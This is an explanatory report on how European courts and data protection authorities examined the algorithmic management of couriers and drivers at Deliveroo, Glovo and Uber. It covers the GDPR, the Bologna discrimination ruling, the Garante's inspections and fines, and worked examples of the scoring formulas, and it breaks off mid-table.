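# What enforcement against gig platforms teaches about inspecting algorithmic decision systems

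## How delivery and ride-hailing apps manage workers, and who may inspect them

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or remove workers, with or without a human manager. It took hold first in food delivery and ride-hailing, where companies, usually called platforms, organise work through an app on the worker's phone. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people who work through apps in the European Union at about 43 million and describes the same methods spreading to cleaning, care work and translation.

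Several European authorities have examined this software. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from three decisions by the Italian data protection authority, the Garante. Two followed inspections in the summer of 2019. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) concerns the Italian arm of Deliveroo, a British delivery company, and Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) concerns the Italian subsidiary of Glovo, a delivery company from Barcelona. The Garante examined Glovo again between December 2022 and July 2023, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) reports its findings.

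### A courier's week

The example here is a courier who delivers for Glovo in an Italian city. The sequence is typical, though some details changed between the two rounds of inspection and other companies did some things differently.

Glovo's app first checks the courier's identity. The courier photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software from Jumio, an American supplier, compares the two. Later, the app requests new selfies at random moments. If a check fails, the app locks the calendar in which the courier books hours, and the courier can lose the account. Glovo suspended the check in July 2022 because a bug sometimes closed the app halfway through, and the server logged the closure as a failed attempt. The company told the Garante that this could have blocked couriers without justification.

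To allocate working hours, Glovo estimated how many couriers each slot would need, based on past orders and the share of couriers who failed to turn up or refused orders, and opened that many places. It then let couriers into the booking calendar in order of their excellence score, its rating of each courier. Those with low scores got access later and might find the good hours gone. Couriers who booked a slot had to check in between 25 minutes before it started and 10 minutes after. The system removed from the slot anyone who missed check-in, left the area, switched off location tracking or disconnected.

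Once the slot begins, the software offers each order to one courier. In December 2022 Glovo listed five inputs for the Garante: the courier's vehicle, the courier's position, the distance to the pick-up point, the distance from there to the customer, and the phone's battery level. At the inspection in July 2023 the company also mentioned the cash the courier was carrying and any orders already assigned from the same shop. In 2019 the courier saw an approximate fee with the offer, but saw the exact pick-up address only after accepting and the exact delivery address only after collecting the order. At Deliveroo, a courier had 60 seconds to take an order before the system passed it to someone else.

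For pay, Glovo described to the Garante in 2019 a fee with three parts: a base amount that varied by city, a rate per kilometre, and five cents for each minute of waiting at the restaurant after the first "10/15". Written out:

fee = B + r × d + 0.05 × max(0, w − w₀)

Here B is the city's base amount in euros, r the rate per kilometre, d the distance, w the minutes of waiting and w₀ the unpaid waiting time. Glovo sometimes added a percentage bonus, for example when it rained. The formula is simple, but checking a payslip requires the exact settings. A courier who waits 25 minutes earns 75 cents for the wait if w₀ is 10 and 50 cents if it is 15.

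After the delivery, the customer can give a thumbs up or thumbs down. In 2019, a customer who chose thumbs down picked a reason from a list, and only two reasons (an unprofessional courier or badly transported goods) lowered the score. Couriers could see their totals but not which order a bad mark came from, which made it hard to dispute. Deliveroo told the Garante that it attached the customer's rating to the order, not the rider.

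Glovo periodically ran background searches of its databases for patterns that suggested fraud. One was an account that booked two or more slots on different days in less than a second, which suggests a bot. Another was two accounts in the same person's name that were active in different cities at once, which suggests that the courier has handed one of them over to someone else. The searches flag suspicious accounts, and a flag can start the procedure for closing the account.

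Couriers can lose access to the app in two ways. A block suspends the account, so the courier earns nothing until they do something such as depositing cash, renewing a document or completing a training course. Glovo's system imposed blocks automatically, using data such as the cash balance, document expiry dates and total earnings, and staff then examined whatever the courier sent in. Deactivation closes the account, usually permanently. Glovo began by emailing the courier to explain the suspicion, and the courier had six days to reply while the account stayed suspended. The operations team considered any reply, and couriers who didn't reply were sent a termination letter. The Garante obtained totals for 2022 showing 6,369 deactivations and 53,861 blocks, in a year when some 36,500 couriers delivered at least one order. Blocks were more than eight times as common as deactivations, though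 they get less attention.

Uber's ride-hailing system suspended drivers automatically on suspicion of fraud or after low customer reviews, and closed their accounts if the reviews stayed low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The case covers 2018 to 2022. "Drivers were deactivated without warning," the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed.

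### Formula, model and optimiser

At least three kinds of software make up what people call "the algorithm", and an inspector needs different evidence for each.

A written formula is a rule that somebody chose. Examples include the pay calculation, the excellence score (a weighted sum of a few measurements) and the fraud checks that Glovo disclosed, such as "two bookings within a second". An inspector who has the rule, its settings on the relevant date and the courier's data can redo the calculation and compare the answer with the platform's. The usual obstacle is the settings, which vary by city and change over time.

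A statistical model learns its rule from examples rather than having a person write it. Face matching is the clearest case in the courier's week. The software scores how similar two photographs are, and the company sets the threshold for a pass. Reading the code explains little about why one courier failed. The useful evidence is the model version, the threshold, and test results showing how often the system is wrong and for whom. To re-run a single decision, an inspector also needs the original images, if the company kept them.

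An optimiser matches all the open orders with free couriers at once, giving each order one courier and using no courier twice. It chooses the matching with the lowest total on some measure, such as travel time. Suppose courier A is 2 minutes from order 1 and 3 minutes from order 2, while courier B is 4 minutes from order 1 and 9 from order 2. Sending the nearest courier, A, to order 1 leaves B with order 2, for a total of 11 minutes. The optimiser sends B to order 1 and A to order 2, for a total of 7. A's own data don't show why a courier farther away got order 1, because the reason was B's position. An inspector would need a snapshot of every courier available at that moment and the definition of the measure the optimiser minimises.

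Glovo's system may not have been an optimiser in this sense. The company told the Garante in 2019 that the algorithm tended to pick the courier nearest to the pick-up point, with adjustments, which could also describe a fairly simple rule. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, notes that Glovo never clarified exactly how the assignment algorithm, known internally as Jarvis, interacted with the excellence score. This was difficult to establish partly because Glovo's Italian company could set local parameters but could not change the assignment algorithm, which its Spanish parent had developed and ran. Deliveroo's Italian company likewise said that its British parent determined how the system processed riders' data. Inspectors who visit a platform's Milan office may therefore find nobody there who controls the code.

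### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, comes up in these cases more often than any other law. It covers personal data in general and has no chapter on platforms. The cases rely mainly on seven parts of it.

| Provision | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Article 5 | Companies must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect no more than they need, keep it accurate, delete it in time, and be able to demonstrate all this. |
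| Articles 13 and 14 | Companies must tell people what they do with their data, including whether they make automated decisions, by what logic and with what consequences. |
| Article 15 | Anyone may make an access request for their own data and for the same information about automated decisions. |
| Article 22 | Companies may not take decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone, except where a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. |
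| Article 25 | Companies must build data protection into the design and default settings of their systems. |
| Article 35 | Companies must write an impact assessment before starting high-risk processing. |
| Article 58 | Data protection authorities may demand information, enter premises, examine equipment, issue corrective orders, ban processing and impose fines. |

Article 22 causes the most argument, and a company can breach it in two ways. It can make an automated decision that no exception covers, as the Dutch authority found Uber had done. It can also rely on the exception for contracts or consent but fail to provide the required safeguards, which are human intervention, a chance for the worker to give their side, and a way to contest the decision. The Garante accepted that Glovo's contracts with its couriers brought it within an exception, but faulted it over the safeguards.

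Companies usually reply that a person was involved. Under European guidelines, which the Garante applied, that involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this defence further in case C-634/21, holding that an automated score can itself count as the decision when whoever acts on it relies on it decisively. Inspectors therefore need to establish what the person could see and how often they disagreed with the software, not just that someone was involved.

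An honest impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR is the best overview of the system that an outsider is likely to get. In 2019 neither Glovo nor Deliveroo had written one for its couriers' data.

The GDPR caps fines for breaches of Articles 25 and 35 at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap rises to €20 million or 4% for breaches of Articles 5, 13 to 15 and 22, and for disobeying an authority's order. Uber's fine of €824,990,000 was possible only under the 4% limit, which implies a turnover of at least €20.6 billion. The Garante fined Glovo's Italian company far less for a longer list of breaches, €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024. The second fine concerned the data of more than 35,000 couriers, according to Eurofound (2024), the EU's agency for research on working conditions.

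### Four kinds of inspector

A data protection authority decides whether a company handled personal data lawfully, which for automated decisions includes whether a human was meaningfully involved. It can act on a complaint or on its own initiative. Italy's authority, the Garante, sent a specialist unit of the financial police, the Guardia di Finanza, on its first visits in the second Glovo case. Company staff opened the live systems in front of the officers, who recorded what they saw and took copies, and the company later answered further questions in writing. Lying to the Garante is a criminal offence. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its European headquarters normally takes the lead, so complaints from 171 French Uber drivers went to the Dutch authority in The Hague.

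Labour inspectors check whether a worker is in fact an employee and, if so, whether the company has paid the wages and social security contributions it owes. The International Labour Organization's 1947 convention on labour inspection lets them enter workplaces without notice, question staff in private and demand the records that employment law requires. These powers suit a factory better than a delivery company, whose couriers work on the street and whose most revealing records may be database tables that no labour statute mentions. But labour inspectors routinely talk to workers, who know things about an app that its documentation leaves out.

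A civil court decides the dispute that the parties bring to it and works mostly with the evidence they supply, though it can order a company to hand over documents. Its advantage is the burden of proof, which lets a judge who cannot see inside a system rule against a company that fails to prove its claims about that system. According to the Garante, a court in Palermo did this in 2023, after Glovo's Italian company claimed that humans were involved in its automated systems but did not prove it.

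Criminal prosecutors have the strongest tools. They can seize servers and phones, question witnesses, commission technical experts and, with a judge's approval, intercept communications. They also have the hardest case to make, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed a crime. Some measures come before a conviction and require less proof. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in 2026 a court in Milan put Glovo's and Deliveroo's Italian companies under judicial supervision because of suspected labour exploitation. Two newer EU laws, the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act, add to the powers of all four.

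Unions, companies and governments have usually fought over employment status because large sums depend on it. The Spanish authorities, for example, are seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines. Status matters less for inspecting software, because the GDPR protects anyone whose data a company processes, and Article 22 therefore applies to freelance couriers as well as employees. Many status cases depend on the wording of contracts or on who owns the bicycle, and are of little use for understanding algorithms. The more useful cases depend on whether the app directed the work through its rankings, tracking and penalties for refusal, because inspectors had to establish what the software did.

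The cases differ in law, country and purpose, but the same three questions apply to each: what the inspector asked for, how much of the company's answer the inspector could verify rather than take on trust, and what the authority or court then ordered the company to do.

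## Deliveroo in Italy: a rider ranking before a court and a regulator

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their working hours through a ranking. A labour court in Bologna examined the ranking because three trade unions sued, and the Garante did so on its own initiative, as part of a wider look at how the company handled riders' data. The court issued its order on 31 December 2020 (full text in Tribunale di Bologna, 2021). *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) calls the order the first Italian court decision on discrimination by an algorithm, and probably the first in Europe. The Garante issued its decision in July 2021.

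### How the ranking worked

Deliveroo called the booking system SSB, for "self-service booking". Every Monday, riders could open a calendar and book sessions for the following week until the places ran out. Martino Madelli, who testified for Deliveroo, said that the 15% of riders with the best statistics could open it at 11:00, the next 25% at 15:00 and everyone else at 17:00. Deliveroo froze the statistics each Sunday and sent each rider a notification with their time.

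The statistics measured reliability and peak participation. Reliability was how often a rider turned up for sessions they had booked and not cancelled. Turning up meant logging in within 15 minutes of the start, from inside the right zone, which the app checked by GPS. A rider who logged in after 16 minutes could still deliver, but the session counted as missed. Peak participation was how often the rider was available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings. Deliveroo told the court that the peak ran from 20:00 to 22:00, but told the Garante that it ran from 19:00 to 21:00. Neither decision explains the difference, though the company may have changed the setting.

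Both measures covered 14 days. Deliveroo never disclosed exactly how it calculated them or how it combined them into a rank. It did describe reliability to the Garante as the percentage of booked sessions that the rider attended, which suggests something like this:

reliability = sessions attended / sessions booked and not cancelled

Under this formula, a rider who attends 19 of 20 sessions scores 95%. If the same rider misses three more of them because of a strike, the score falls to 80%. Small changes in the score could affect a rider's group. Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, said he dropped from the 15:00 group to the 17:00 group when his reliability fell from 86% to 81%.

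The booking time mattered because the good sessions went quickly. Prisco estimated that he could book up to 40 hours a week in the 11:00 group, 13 to 17 hours in the 15:00 group, and one or two hours in the 17:00 group, where he sometimes found nothing. Madelli gave no figures but agreed that riders who could book earlier had more choice.

Deliveroo replied that booking was optional, since a rider could also log in without a booking if a session had room. Prisco said he had never found a session with room. Madelli thought some places would normally remain, but accepted that bookings could fill every place in some time slots, especially in the mornings. The judge concluded that logging in without a booking was probably a marginal alternative, at least in some areas. That is consistent with what Deliveroo told the Garante in June 2020, when it said it had no zones in Italy yet where riders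 worked entirely by free login.

### The unions' case

The three unions were Bologna branches of CGIL, a national union confederation. They sued on 16 December 2019, arguing that the ranking punished riders for striking, because a rider who strikes during a booked session misses it. They made the same argument about riders who were ill, had a disability or had to look after a child. They also alleged that Deliveroo had introduced the ranking around the time of the first rider strikes in 2017 and 2018, but the judge, Chiara Zompì, did not rely on that allegation.

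A 2019 Italian law extends protection against discrimination to self-employed delivery riders, so the judge did not have to decide whether riders were employees. Italy's highest civil court had recently held that trade union activity falls under "personal convictions", one of the grounds that discrimination law protects. Italian law also lets unions sue over discrimination against a group when the victims cannot be identified directly, so the unions did not have to name a rider who had lost work. The court therefore did not need to reconstruct one rider's ranking from the company's data.

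The judge found indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. A rider who went on strike necessarily missed any session booked for that time. Missing a session lowered the rider's reliability, and could also lower peak participation if the session fell on a weekend evening. Worse statistics could move the rider to a later booking time, which meant fewer chances to work. The system treated a striking rider the same as one who had stayed away for a trivial reason. Deliveroo acknowledged that its system did not take account of why a rider was absent, and presented this as proper for self-employed workers, but the judge held that disregarding the reason was what made the system discriminatory.

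Deliveroo argued that a rider who was ill or on strike could log in and then decline every order. But riders had to travel to the delivery zone to log in, so strikers would have had to turn up for work to avoid a penalty, and riders ill at home could not log in. The judge also rejected the argument that strikers should cancel beforehand, because Deliveroo could then have replaced them, removing most of the strike's effect, and Italian courts had already accepted strikes without notice.

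Some of the most useful evidence came from Deliveroo's own witness, Madelli, who explained that staff corrected a rider's statistics in two situations, after an accident that kept the rider from working consecutive shifts and after a technical failure of the site. They used a program that simulated attendance or removed the missed session from the calculation. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could take account of the reasons for an absence when it wanted to, and had chosen not to for strikes or illness. Reading the ranking formula alone would probably not have revealed this, because the exceptions were in the company's internal procedures.

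Lawyers have disagreed about whether the case involved direct or indirect discrimination. Fassina (2021), writing as head of CGIL's legal office, reports in *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo* that the unions had argued indirect discrimination. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, treats the case as direct discrimination on union grounds. The distinction matters because a company can justify indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means, but this defence is generally not available for direct discrimination. The rule affected every striker who had a booking, which supports classifying it as direct discrimination, but it also affected many people who were absent for other reasons, which counts against that classification.

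### The burden of proof

In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to prove the claim. In Italian discrimination cases, under a 2011 decree that reflects EU law, the claimant only has to put forward facts, which may include statistics, from which a court can presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none. To supply those facts, the unions relied on the standard contract, Deliveroo's web pages for riders and witness testimony.

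The rule mattered most in a dispute over late cancellations. The unions said that cancelling a session with less than 24 hours' notice damaged a rider's statistics. Deliveroo said that riders could cancel up to the start of a session without affecting them. The calculation behind the statistics would have settled the dispute, but Deliveroo never produced it. The judge held that the company had to prove its version, if only because Italian courts generally expect proof from the party with access to the evidence. She added that Deliveroo's failure to explain the algorithm made a deeper examination impossible.

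She therefore relied on the available evidence. Deliveroo told riders on its website that a late cancellation did not count against reliability, but that the day would count among the 14 worked days used to calculate their statistics and might lower them. Madelli first testified that late cancellation made no difference. He then confirmed that the day counted among the 14, and finally accepted that this could occasionally lower peak participation, though not reliability.

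This could happen when a day with a late cancellation enters a 14-day window and pushes out an older day. If the rider worked a peak evening on that older day, their peak participation falls. Reliability could fall too, despite what Madelli said, if the formula above is right. Suppose a rider has attended 17 of 20 sessions (85%), and the day that drops out contained four sessions, all attended. The rider now has 13 out of 16, or 81%. Prisco described a drop of about this size after cancelling weekend sessions late. The example shows only that his account is plausible, since the real formula may have been different.

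Deliveroo also had to justify the disadvantage to strikers by showing that its aim was legitimate and its means were appropriate and necessary. It argued that tracking missed sessions was legitimate because riders were self-employed, but the judge found this too abstract and unsupported by evidence. Deliveroo therefore lost on both justification and late cancellation because it had not proved its case. The ruling was enough for the unions, but it adds little to what is known about the software because it rests partly on the company's failure to provide evidence.

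### What the court could still order

By the time of the ruling, Deliveroo had dropped the ranking. On 10 November 2020 the company told the court that, since 2 November, statistics no longer affected when riders could book, and asked the judge to close the case because there was nothing left to decide. She refused. Deliveroo still denied that the system had discriminated, and the unions still wanted a declaration and damages.

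The change did limit the remedy, because the judge could not order Deliveroo to stop something it had already stopped. The unions had asked for changes to the ranking and a plan to remove the discrimination. Instead, the court ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and in the "frequently asked questions" section of its platform, and to pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. It awarded the unions €50,000 in damages, plus interest and €7,254 in legal fees. The judge set the damages partly as a deterrent, taking into account that Deliveroo had used the system openly and systematically across Italy. The damages compensated the unions for harm to the interests they represent, and riders received nothing under the order. The order also did not require Deliveroo to disclose the old formula or show how the new arrangements treated strikers.

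### Two days in Deliveroo's systems

The Garante's inspectors had visited Deliveroo's Milan office on 19 and 20 June 2019, six months before the unions sued. The group's data protection officer and a representative of the British parent company, Roofoods, were present. On the first day the company explained its operations and handed over its register of data processing, which the GDPR requires. On the second day the inspectors accessed the systems, including the Atlas order management software, the payment system, and the archives of chats and calls. Deliveroo sent further documents on 10 July, including lists of who could access each system and which situations triggered an alert about a rider.

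The inspectors could check some of what the company had told them by looking at its live systems. According to the Garante Privacy decision, the register listed a 28-day storage period for recorded calls with riders, but the system showed a year. The opening screen of Atlas displayed riders from every country where the group operated, including countries outside the EU. Italian staff were not supposed to look at those records under company policy, but the software did not block access. The inspectors also opened individual riders' past orders and saw maps of the routes, which Deliveroo kept for six months.

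Other findings came from comparing the company's statements with each other. In its privacy notice, Deliveroo told riders that the app recorded their location intermittently while they were online, but its data protection officer told the inspectors that the app recorded it every 12 seconds.

The documents also showed how closely Deliveroo monitored riders. Atlas raised an alert if, for example, a rider had moved less than 50 metres in the five minutes after accepting an order, and customer service would then contact the rider. The systems held each rider's acceptance rate over the last 100 orders, attendance over the last 14 days and share of sessions cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice. The parties later argued about these late cancellations in Bologna, but the stored data does not prove that they affected the ranking. The company told the inspectors that it stored cancellations but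 did not use them in the score, and the decision reports no recalculation that would have tested this.

### The order-assignment software

Deliveroo used separate software, called Frank, to assign orders to riders who were already working. Some commentary confuses Frank with the ranking. Fava describes Frank as the algorithm for scheduling sessions, and the title of Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) names Frank as the discriminatory algorithm. But Deliveroo told the court that Frank only assigned orders and did not use riders' statistics, and the Garante also used the name for the order-assignment software. The difference matters because Deliveroo abandoned the ranking but, as far as the Garante could tell, kept Frank.

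The Garante learned very little about Frank. It established from the company's statements and privacy notice that the software used at least the rider's position and type of vehicle, and the locations of the restaurant and the customer. The decision does not mention any examination of code, weightings or assignment logs. The Garante reasoned that, unless Frank assigned orders at random, it had to prioritise riders by some criteria drawn from the data. This inference is fair, but it does not identify the criteria.

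On one point the Garante seems to have gone further than its evidence. It wrote that the system for distributing shifts also used customers' ratings and the number of orders a rider completed. Deliveroo had said that refusing orders did not affect the score and that it attached ratings to orders rather than riders. The Garante may have been right, but it cited no record or test that contradicted the company.

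Deliveroo's Italian company also argued that it was not responsible because its British parent controlled the system. The Garante rejected this argument without needing to see any code. The Italian company collected the data, used the platform every day, could set extra pay for public holidays, and had itself abandoned the ranking in Italy.

### The Garante's findings and orders

The main dispute was whether the ranking affected riders enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Deliveroo said it caused only minor inconvenience, since it merely limited a rider's chance of booking preferred times and places. The Garante replied that the system gave people access to work or denied it, and cited the Bologna ruling in support. Nardocci (2021) sees the Garante's 2021 orders against Deliveroo and Glovo as following the court's lead. As in the Glovo case, the Garante accepted that the contract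 exception could apply but found that the safeguards were missing. It also found no sign that Deliveroo regularly checked its algorithms for errors or discrimination.

The other infringements involved most aspects of how Deliveroo handled riders' data. It had given riders vague or misleading information, kept data too long, let staff see more than their jobs required and kept an incomplete data-processing register. It had no impact assessment, and explained this with an undated, unsigned note concluding that none was necessary. Italian employment law also requires either a union agreement or permission from the labour inspectorate to monitor workers remotely, and the Garante found that Deliveroo had monitored riders with neither.

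On 22 July 2021 the Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million. About 8,000 riders worked for the company in Italy at the time of the inspection, so the fine was roughly €310 per rider. Deliveroo could settle by paying half before the appeal deadline.

The corrective orders dealt more directly with the software than anything the Bologna court had ordered. Deliveroo had 60 days to explain to riders how it currently assigned deliveries and what it was doing with the data from the old ranking, to write an impact assessment, and to provide the missing safeguards. It also had to start checking whether its algorithms produced correct results and avoided discrimination, and finish within a further 90 days. It had to repeat a similar check on customer feedback each time it changed how feedback affected scores.

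In these orders, the Garante left Deliveroo to choose the testing method and the acceptable error rate, and did not require an outside auditor. It asked for a compliance report within 90 days but allowed up to 150 days for the checks, so Deliveroo could have reported before it had any results. The decision came more than two years after the inspection, when the ranking had been gone for over eight months.

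### How much work did riders lose?

The court and the Garante reached compatible conclusions using different methods. The court inferred an effect from a rule that treated all absences alike. The Garante examined the company's systems and records, so it had much stronger evidence of what data Deliveroo collected and who could see it. Neither measured how many hours of work riders lost because of the ranking.

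The only figures were Prisco's estimates of his own bookings. Average hours for each group would not have shown the effect of booking times, because people who wanted little work would tend to end up in the 17:00 group. A better test would compare riders just above and just below a cut-off. Their records would be almost identical, so a large difference in the hours they booked would probably come from the booking time itself. To test the effect of strikes, an analyst could compare how rankings changed after a known strike date for riders who took part and riders who worked that day. Deliveroo's systems held much of the necessary data and the Garante had the power to demand it, but neither decision reports an analysis of this kind.

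Neither legal test required a measurement of the size of the effect. Potential disadvantage was enough for the court, so Purificato (2021), in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, describes the ruling as a finding about the system's "potentially discriminatory nature". But anyone trying to compensate individual riders would need to know the size. It is also unclear how long a penalty lasted. A missed session should have dropped out of the statistics after 14 days of work, but a rider in the 17:00 group might have needed a long time to work those days, and would have had trouble booking the weekend evenings that could improve their rank.

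Some of the harm would not have appeared in the data. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, testified that whenever her union proposed a strike, riders objected that it would damage their future work as well as cost them a day's pay. A rider who decided not to strike for this reason would look like any other working rider in Deliveroo's records. The court could learn about this from people who organised riders, but the Garante could not have found it in its two days inspecting the company's systems.

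## Glovo in Italy: two inspections by the data protection authority

The Garante's inspectors first visited Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, on 16 and 17 July 2019, four weeks after their visit to Deliveroo. The Garante fined Foodinho in 2021. After a courier died in October 2022, it opened a second case, sent inspectors three more times and fined Foodinho again in November 2024. The second case is more useful for learning how to inspect such a system, because the inspectors collected data files as well as descriptions, and the Garante compared the two.

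### The 2021 decision

In July 2019 Foodinho's staff opened the company's systems for the inspectors while a member of the Spanish parent's legal office took part by phone from Barcelona. According to the 2021 Garante Privacy decision, the excellence score then ran from 0 to 100 and covered a courier's last 50 orders. High-demand hours and "platform productivity" counted for 35% each, customers' ratings for 15%, delivered orders for 10%, and ratings from shops and restaurants for 5%. The score also had coefficients for rejecting and reassigning orders. To help new couriers, Glovo reserved some places in each slot for a second booking round in which the score didn't matter.

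The inspectors could not open the scores, which were in a spreadsheet on Google Docs, from the general manager's account, but they could from the head of operations' account. They also confirmed that staff could change the number of deliveries a courier needed for full marks on experience, separately for each city.

In August 2019 Foodinho sent written descriptions of the algorithms that calculated the score and assigned orders. According to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the Garante still concluded that the company had disclosed only part of how they worked.

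On 10 June 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million in a case covering about 19,000 couriers. It found that Foodinho used both the excellence score and Jarvis, the order-assignment system, to make automated decisions without the safeguards that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. The other findings were much like those against Deliveroo: unclear privacy notices, long storage periods, broad staff access, no impact assessment, and remote monitoring without a union agreement or a permit. Foodinho had 60 days to make corrections and a further 90 to finish checking its algorithms.

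Because a Spanish company owned the platform, the case involved a joint operation with Spain's data protection authority. In November 2019 that authority agreed that Italy could deal with Foodinho, whose processing substantially affected only couriers working in Italy.

### The fine in court

Foodinho appealed, and in April 2022 a court in Milan annulled the decision because the fine was too high. Resta (2023) explains in *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* that the court calculated the fine to be 7.29% of the turnover of the Italian company, not the whole group. This implies that the company's turnover was about €36 million. The court took the maximum fine to be 4% of turnover, or about €1.4 million, and thought it had no power to reduce the fine itself.

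The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, overturned this ruling on 22 September 2023. It held that the limit of 4% of turnover applies only when it exceeds €20 million, meaning turnover is above €500 million, so the maximum fine for Foodinho was €20 million. The court also held that judges may change the amount of a fine, and sent the case back to Milan. Foodinho did not resume the case there, so the 2021 decision became final.

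The court also addressed Foodinho's argument, which the company would use again, that Italy had no jurisdiction over a platform run from Spain. According to the summary in Foroeuropeo's *Personalita' (diritti della)* (2023), it is a question of fact whether the Italian company or its foreign parent decides how to use couriers' data. If the Italian company decides, the Garante can act against it.

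The Milan court's annulment of Foodinho's earlier penalty was in force from April 2022 to September 2023, which covers every inspection visit in the second case. The annulment may explain some of Foodinho's inaction, but the deadlines in the 2021 decision should have run out before the court ruled.

### The message to Sebastian Galassi's account

On 1 October 2022 Sebastian Galassi had a fatal road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Glovo. The 2024 Garante Privacy decision reconstructs what happened next. On the evening of 2 October, Foodinho managers received a news agency report that a courier working for Glovo had died. At 9:01 the next morning, a manager in the operations team told an employee on Slack to disable the account "as for the others". The employee did so, and the system sent a message to Galassi's account saying that Glovo had deactivated it for breaching the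 terms and conditions. His family made the message public.

Foodinho said it had disabled the account to stop anyone else from using it, and called the message a human error. The Garante disagreed. The employee had to choose a reason from a menu with no entry for death, and chose "other". The system then sent its standard message, as it did whenever an account changed status. The employee told the inspectors that he or she had not known about the automatic email, which the parent company handled. The Garante took the manager's remark about "the others" as a sign that Foodinho had followed the same procedure in similar cases.

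The fault therefore affected living couriers too. A courier with an expired document, or one who still had six days to answer a suspicion of fraud, got a message that sounded final and did not mention that Glovo could restore the account. The Garante might never have found this by reading the rules for closing accounts, because they did not mention the message.

### What the inspectors saw on each visit

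Officers of the Guardia di Finanza carried out the first two rounds of visits. They watched and asked questions while Foodinho's staff used the live system from their own accounts.

On 13 and 14 December 2022, the head of operations opened the Live Map, which showed couriers' positions in any city where Glovo operated. Clicking on a courier brought up their phone number, vehicle and working hours, and another click brought up their documents and past deliveries. The officers checked Galassi's record, which read "DISABLED (Reason-other)". The platform still held data from accounts closed as far back as 2016, and full maps of delivery routes from October 2018 onwards.

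In July 2019 the inspectors had recorded that Glovo kept route maps for about ten months and then only the start and end points. Ten months before that visit was September 2018, very close to the date of the oldest surviving maps. Glovo may have stopped deleting maps soon after the first inspection, or it may only have begun saving full routes in autumn 2018, in which case the inspectors mistook the start of the records for a deletion rule. Foodinho later said that it had set a limit of ten months and found it too short, which supports the first explanation. The inspectors could not have distinguished between the two from the maps stored on one day, but they could have done so by checking the deletion settings or returning a month later.

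Two weeks after the December visit, Foodinho sent written answers and an expert report on how it closed accounts. The officers returned on 28 February and 1 March 2023. This time an operations analyst retrieved the totals for 2022: 6,369 deactivations and 53,861 blocks. In the record of the visit, the second figure counts blocked accounts, but elsewhere the Garante says it counts block operations. The figure far exceeds the number of active couriers, so it must include repeated blocks, accounts of couriers who made no deliveries, or both.

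The officers also copied the data behind the expert report. One file, result.csv, became the most useful piece of evidence in the case. It listed deactivations with the reason the operator had entered.

Inspectors visited on 26 and 27 July 2023, after the Garante received a report about the courier app, which independent researchers had also studied from outside. They tried the links to the privacy notice on the login pages of the website and the app, and neither worked. They then looked at the data passing between the app and Glovo's servers, and found a value called "rating" alongside the excellence score.

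Foodinho's representatives said they did not know what it meant. The inspectors looked for it in the databases, and the record of the visit at first describes it as a component of the excellence score. They then found a table of ratings between 0 and 1, based on customer feedback, and exported the Italian entries. The company then said that these ratings belonged to a way of working that Glovo did not use in Italy, and that since 2021 the app had received a fixed value of 4.5 for every courier. The inspectors sent a request to the server using an operations employee's login, and it returned 4.5. This confirmed the value the app received, but one request could not rule out other uses of the ratings in the table.

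While preparing its written answers after the July visit, Foodinho also discovered leftover code in its app that might still have been sending couriers' identification numbers to Google. It also found that the app had permanently enabled a setting that sent precise locations to Braze, a company that delivers messages to app users. Foodinho corrected this on 22 August 2023. Until then, according to the Garante, the app could transmit a courier's location even when the courier had not opened it. The inspectors did not know this at the time of the visit, and apparently Foodinho didn't either.

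### A worked example of the excellence score

By 2023 Glovo had replaced the scoring formula it described in 2019. The new score used four measures over a courier's last 28 days on the platform, not necessarily consecutive: orders delivered ("contribution"), how often the courier booked a slot and failed to check in ("no-show"), customer ratings, and the share of high-demand hours worked. There were six high-demand hours a week, usually on Saturday and Sunday evenings.

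Each city had its own weights. For Florence, where Galassi worked, Foodinho gave the inspectors these:

score = 0.45 × contribution + 0.05 × no-show + 0.33 × customer rating + 0.17 × high-demand hours

Before adding up the measures, the system rescaled each one so that the lowest courier in the city got 0 and the highest got 5:

rescaled value = 5 × (courier's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

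Foodinho gave the example of a city where values run from 4 to 5. A courier with 4.8 then gets 4 and a courier with 4.6 gets 3, so a difference of 0.2 becomes a whole point.

The next example applies Florence's weights to invented couriers and leaves out the extra weight that Glovo gave to recent days. Rescaling changes only the customer ratings, which run from 4 to 5, because the other measures already cover the full range from 0 to 5. Courier A has a slightly better customer rating, and courier B has delivered more orders.

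| Invented values | Courier A | Courier B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| No-show (5 means no missed slots) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| High-demand hours | 2.0 | 2.0 |
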